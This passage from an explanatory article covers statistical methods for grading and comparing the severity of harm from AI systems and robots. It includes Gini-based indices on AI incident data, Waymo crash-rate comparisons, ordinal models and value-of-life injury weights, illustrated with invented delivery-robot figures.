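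Political and economic harm had the highest value, at 0.85, and physical harm had 0.73. Randomly swapping up to five pairs of neighbouring groups barely changed the ranking. But larger changes to the order of the groups can put the value for physical harm anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86.

### Indices that ignore which grade is worse

In September 2026, Giudici and colleagues proposed two further indices for the MIT data, based on the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini index is 0 if everyone earns the same and close to 1 if one person in a large population earns everything. The new indices treat the five severity grades as the people and the number of incidents in each grade as that person's income.

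For each type of harm, Giudici and colleagues made a table with five rows, one for each grade from 1 to 5. The three columns count the incidents in each grade for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. One of the indices, the relative distance-Gini, is calculated in three steps:

1. Divide every count by the average of its column.
2. Find the distance between each row and every other row, by squaring the differences in the three columns, adding them and taking the square root.
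3. Add up the distances, counting each pair of rows twice, and divide by 150 (2 × 3 columns × 5² rows).

The calculation doesn't use the grades, so swapping the labels "negligible" and "catastrophic" would leave the distances between rows, and therefore the index, unchanged. Reordering the rows doesn't change the other index, a volume-Gini, either.

Suppose all the incidents had the same grade in all three columns. Each column's average would be a fifth of the incidents, so dividing by it would turn the full row into 5, 5, 5 and leave the other four rows at 0, 0, 0. The distance between the full row and an empty one is √75, or 8.66. There are four such pairs, each counted twice, so the distances add up to 69.3, and dividing by 150 gives an index of 0.462. The index would be the same whether all the incidents were harmless or all were catastrophic. If the incidents were spread evenly over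 the five grades, so that a fifth were catastrophic, the index would be 0.

Environmental harm ranks first on this index, at 0.4612. The table compares the index with the mean direct ratings derived from the AIH values.

| Type of harm | Mean direct rating | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 1.37 | 0.3784 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
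| Differential treatment | 1.33 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 1.14 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Property | 1.06 | 0.4500 |
| Infrastructure | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

Environmental harm comes first because almost all its ratings are 1, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls "negligible". The index ranks the ten types in the reverse order of their mean direct ratings, except for one swap between neighbours. The volume-Gini ranks them in exactly the reverse order of those means.

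Giudici and colleagues warn that a high AIH value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity, more frequent harm or more people affected. They recommend considering the values alongside other information about the incidents. Yet they suggest that the types with the highest values may deserve closer examination when organisations decide which harms to reduce. With these data, organisations that followed this suggestion would look more closely at the types of harm with the fewest serious ratings.

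Physical harm has the fourth-highest value of the ten. If a hundred of the incidents now rated "negligible" for physical harm had instead killed someone, the value would fall because the ratings would be less concentrated in one grade.

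## Which statistics can severity grades support?

Counting deaths requires no assumption about how far apart the grades on a scale are. Some other methods use the order of the grades but nothing more, while estimating total harm requires assigning a number to every grade.

Suppose a company runs delivery robots in a city for two years. It grades each injured person's worst injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) and counts deaths separately. The same invented figures illustrate every method below.

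| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury (AIS 1) | 20 | 60 |
| Moderate injury (AIS 2) | 12 | 20 |
| Serious injury (AIS 3) | 6 | 8 |
| Death | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** | **90** |
| Hours of operation | 2 million | 6 million |

### Threshold counts and rates

Injuries more than doubled, but the robots worked three times as many hours. Dividing each threshold count by the hours worked gives a rate. Procedures would be a better denominator for a surgical robot, and miles driven would be better for a car.

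| Threshold | Year 1, per million hours | Year 2, per million hours | Ratio of rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury or death | 20.0 | 15.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Serious injury or death | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 0.15 to 1.2 |
| Death | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.02 to 4.6 |

The intervals come from comparing each year's share of the harm with its share of the hours. Three quarters of the hours fell in year 2, so if the robots were equally dangerous in both years, about 13.5 of the 18 people who died or had serious injuries should have been harmed that year. The actual number was 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that unusual about one time in ten. The calculation assumes that the injuries are independent, so it would understate the role of chance if one runaway robot had hurt several people.

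Deaths are the easiest harm to recognise but give the least certain result here. Because there were only two deaths in each year, the death rate could have fallen to a fortieth of its earlier level or risen more than fourfold.

A count based on a severity threshold should include every harm at or above it. If the company counted serious injuries but left out deaths, a change that turned serious injuries into fatal ones would look like an improvement.

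### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses threshold counts to compare its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the published rates, along with crash counts calculated from the published reductions.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers |
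|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury or death | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |

The 95% reduction therefore depends on about three crashes. An exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the same method gives a much narrower range, 79% to 85%. Both calculations treat the human rate as known, which makes little difference because people drive so many more miles.

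Even the low end of the range for serious crashes is a large improvement on human drivers. But how often the cars seriously hurt people is much less certain, because the top of the range is 14 times the bottom.

The reported reduction in serious crashes has also changed more between updates than the reduction in crashes causing any injury. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes after about 170 million miles and 94% fewer after 220 million (Waymo, 2026), while the reduction for any injury was 82% both times. At the current human rate, each figure for serious crashes corresponds to about three crashes, so the apparent improvement may only reflect more miles driven without another serious crash.

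Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically useful comparison. A fleet with no deaths in 270 million miles could still have a true rate of up to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, by the same exact method.

Police never hear about an estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in crashes with any injury would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse compared with human drivers.

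Waymo adjusts the human rates for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The comparison therefore shows how the cars compare with current traffic on city streets, not with a careful, sober driver. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the mileage and a list of the crashes so that others can check its work.

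The two rates must also use the same unit. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing one company's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would therefore make an average driver look nearly twice as dangerous as they are. Neither measure counts people, so a crash that kills four passengers counts the same as one that kills a single pedestrian.

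### Comparisons that use only the order

Threshold counts leave out differences in severity on either side of the threshold. The company can use all the grades, without assuming how far apart they are, by comparing the share of injuries at or above each grade.

| Severity | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | 50% | 33% |
| Serious or worse | 20% | 11% |
| Death | 5% | 2% |

Year 1 has the higher share in every row, so, unlike with the two factories, no renumbering that keeps the grades in order can change which year has the higher average.

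Another order-only measure is the probability that a random injury from one year is worse than a random injury from the other. There are 40 × 90 = 3,600 possible pairs:

- In 1,376 pairs (38%), the year 1 injury is worse.
- In 732 pairs (20%), the year 2 injury is worse.
- In 1,492 pairs (41%), the grades are the same.

Counting each tie as half gives year 1 a probability of 59%, where 50% would mean no difference. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test (also called the Mann–Whitney test), which checks whether chance could explain such a result, gives p = 0.06. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that injuries became milder.

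Rank methods treat a death as worse than a serious injury but can't reflect how much worse. If year 2 had eight deaths and two serious injuries, instead of two deaths and eight serious injuries, six more people would have died, but the probability for year 1 would fall by less than one percentage point. A rank test should therefore never replace a count of deaths.

These comparisons also describe the injuries that happened without measuring how often injuries happen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) has the same limit because it compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. That comparison requires no mileage data, but it doesn't measure crash rates.

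### The cumulative logit model

A company may also want to allow for other differences between the years, such as new types of robot or different raters. The cumulative logit model can do this while still using only the order of the grades. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the robot data, the equation is:

- log(odds of grade k or worse) = a_k + b × year

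The logarithm is natural, and "year" is 0 for year 1 and 1 for year 2. Each boundary between grades has its own constant, a_k, so the steps between grades need not be equal. The coefficient b measures the change between the years.

Fitting the model gives b = −0.7. Raising e to that power gives an odds ratio of 0.5, so the estimated odds of an injury being serious or worse halved from year 1 to year 2. In year 1, 8 of the 40 injuries were serious or worse, so the odds were 8 to 32, or 0.25. In year 2, the estimated odds were about 0.125, a probability of 11%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.24 to just over 1, so the odds may not have changed.

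The model has only one b, so it assumes that the odds change by the same factor at every boundary. This is the proportional odds assumption. The company can check it by calculating the odds ratio at each boundary directly:

- Moderate or worse: (30/60) / (20/20) = 0.50
- Serious or worse: (10/80) / (8/32) = 0.50
- Death: (2/88) / (2/38) = 0.43

The ratios are close, although the last one depends on four deaths. In the version with eight deaths in year 2, the odds ratio for death would be 1.9, but the model would still give a single ratio of about 0.5. That ratio would indicate milder injuries even though a much larger share were fatal. If the ratios differ this much, the company should estimate a separate coefficient for each boundary or report deaths on their own.

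#### Allowing for strict raters

The model can include a term for each rater's strictness, s_r:

- log(odds of grade k or worse) = a_k + b × year + s_r

A rater with s = 0.7 has about twice the odds of giving a grade at or above any boundary as a rater with s = 0. If the average rater has a 20% chance of calling a particular injury serious or worse, the stricter rater has a 33% chance.

The company can estimate each rater's strictness only if the raters' work overlaps. If Ann grades every injury in year 1 and Ben grades every injury in year 2, lower grades in year 2 could mean that Ben is more lenient or that the injuries were milder, and no model can separate the two explanations. Both should grade the same sample of injuries from each year. Two grades for the same injury aren't independent, so the model also needs a term for each injury.

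The same applies when a language model does the grading. The MIT AI Incident Tracker plans to regrade its whole database with one new model, which avoids comparing old incidents graded by one rater with recent ones graded by another. A database that used the new model only for new incidents would need both models to grade a shared sample.

#### How misgrading hides a trend

Strictness is a consistent tendency, but raters also make random mistakes. Suppose they grade 10% of the milder injuries as serious or worse, and 20% of the serious or fatal ones as milder. The recorded shares of serious or worse injuries would be:

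- Year 1: 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 24%
- Year 2: 0.11 × 0.8 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 18%

The grading errors shrink the recorded gap from 9 percentage points to 6. They also raise the odds ratio from 0.50 to 0.68, so a halving of the odds looks like a fall of about a third. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to grade about 260 injuries a year with perfect grading and about 670 with these errors.

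Random grading mistakes shrink a real difference if the error rates stay the same, but a change in the error rates can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 20% of injuries are truly serious or worse in both years, and a fifth of those are graded too low each year. If clearer instructions reduce the share of milder injuries graded too high from 10% to 5%, the recorded share of serious or worse injuries would fall from 24% to 20% without any change in the injuries.

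### Putting a weight on each injury

None of these methods can show whether 40 fewer minor injuries would make up for one more death. That requires explicit weights.

US transport agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in risk that, together, could be expected to prevent one death. It isn't the price of a particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million, in a table that runs to 2025.

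The agencies value each injury as a fraction of that amount. The US truck and bus safety agency (FMCSA) lists its fractions in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). The US aviation agency (FAA) gives the same fractions in its guide, *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis*, which is the source of the example injuries below.

| AIS grade | Example | Fraction of a death | Value | Step from the grade below |
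|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Sprained finger | 0.003 | $42,600 | 0.003 |
| 2, moderate | Amputated finger | 0.047 | $667,400 | 0.044 |
| 3, serious | Amputated hand | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 0.058 |
| 4, severe | Ruptured spleen | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 0.161 |
| 5, critical | Severed spinal cord | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 0.327 |
| 6, treated as fatal | Death | 1 | $14.2 million | 0.407 |

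The steps between grades are far from equal, and the last is more than nine times as large as the step from minor to moderate. A death counts as much as 21 moderate injuries or 333 minor ones, whereas summing the grades would treat six minor injuries as equal to one death.

With these fractions, the delivery robots caused harm equivalent to 3.25 deaths in year 1 and 3.96 in year 2. The rate per million hours fell from 1.63 to 0.66. But each year had two actual deaths, which make up more than half of that year's total, and one death more or fewer in year 1 would change its total by almost a third. So when deaths are few, weighted totals are no more reliable than counts of deaths.

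Weights can also mislead if the injury grades are too broad. Aviation records often list an injury only as "serious", which usually means AIS 2 or higher. For these, the FAA uses the simple average of the fractions for AIS 2 to 5, which is 0.253. This average would be right if the four grades were equally common. In year 2, the robots caused 28 injuries at AIS 2 or 3. These equal 1.8 deaths if each grade gets its own fraction, but 7.1 if both get the average.

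#### Whose values?

The weights depend on moral judgements as well as data. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that tested its cost-benefit analyses with a child's life valued at twice an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting that the evidence came from only a few studies and that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday (Federal Register, 2026). A single value for everyone avoids that drop, but it is also a moral choice, because it gives no extra weight to the longer life a child stands to lose.

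Health researchers instead use disability weights, which *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* describes as a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Researchers multiply the weight by the time a person lives with the condition, so an injury that lasts ten years counts ten times as much as the same injury lasting one year. The value-of-life fractions already cover the whole injury, so they are not multiplied by its duration.

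Ten health experts set the weights for the 1996 Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares the effects of diseases and injuries. Later versions used answers from more than 60,000 members of the public. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) applied the newer method to 37,318 people in Japan. Participants read short descriptions of two people and chose the healthier one. A statistical model then used their choices to rank 231 conditions and estimate the distances between them.

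To place those results on a scale where 1 means death, the researchers also asked whether it was better to prevent 1,000 deaths or a larger number of lasting disabilities. The answers were split about evenly however severe the disability was, so they couldn't be used. Nomura and colleagues used the answers from the earlier international study instead, so people in Japan supplied only the comparisons between conditions, not the comparison with death.

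The Japanese weights differed from the international ones by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 conditions. Many injuries, including amputations and fractures, had higher weights in Japan. Even the order of conditions can be doubtful. Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the editor*, point out that a set of Chinese weights ranks complete hearing loss as less bad than severe hearing loss.

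Asking patients instead of the public can change the weights even more. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) calculated weights from what 29,770 injured people reported about their own health. The table compares the paper's average first-year weights for hospitalised patients with the long-term weights from the 2013 Global Burden of Disease study.

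| Injury | Global Burden of Disease | Patients' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Severe brain injury | 0.637 | 0.194 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck | 0.296 | 0.373 |
| Hip fracture | 0.058 | 0.281 |
| Severe chest injury | 0.047 | 0.180 |

In the Global Burden of Disease study, a severe brain injury is 11 times as bad as a hip fracture, but the hip fracture is worse in the patients' reports. One possible reason is that the questionnaire covered mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, but not memory or thinking. The reports may also leave out people who were too badly hurt to answer.

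An organisation that uses weights should therefore publish the number of injuries at each grade next to the weighted total, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. The organisation should also repeat the calculation with a second set of weights, because a ranking that changes between sets depends on value judgements as much as on injuries.

### When is a trend in grades a trend in harm?

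Like incident counts, severity grades need a denominator before they can show whether AI agents are becoming more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* gives an example from automated driving. Reports of incidents to the US road safety agency rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving property damage. Estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

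The mileage for 2025 was an estimate based on industry totals and Waymo's announcements. The rate fell if the cars drove more than about 108 million miles that year, and the estimate is far above that.

For most AI agents, nobody publishes even a rough estimate of how much they are used, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. When researchers find a measure of use, it may not cover the same places as the incidents. Abraham and colleagues divided driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database by miles driven in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. Over time, the number of incidents barely changed and the rate fell slightly, but neither trend was statistically significant. The incidents came from several places, so a crash in Arizona raised the rate even though miles driven there weren't counted. As companies expand outside California, this mismatch could make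 the cars look more dangerous even if they aren't.

Comparisons between years also require stable reporting. If a database misses half of all injuries every year, the error cancels out, but the comparison is distorted if coverage improves, especially if it improves more for minor injuries than for deaths.

For example, suppose the delivery robot company recorded only half of the minor injuries in year 1 but all of them in year 2. The true number of minor injuries in year 1 would then be 40, not 20, and two thirds of injuries would be minor in both years. Almost all of the apparent shift towards milder injuries would have come from better records. The rate of serious injuries and deaths would still have fallen from 4.0 to 1.7 per million hours, because the company missed only minor injuries.
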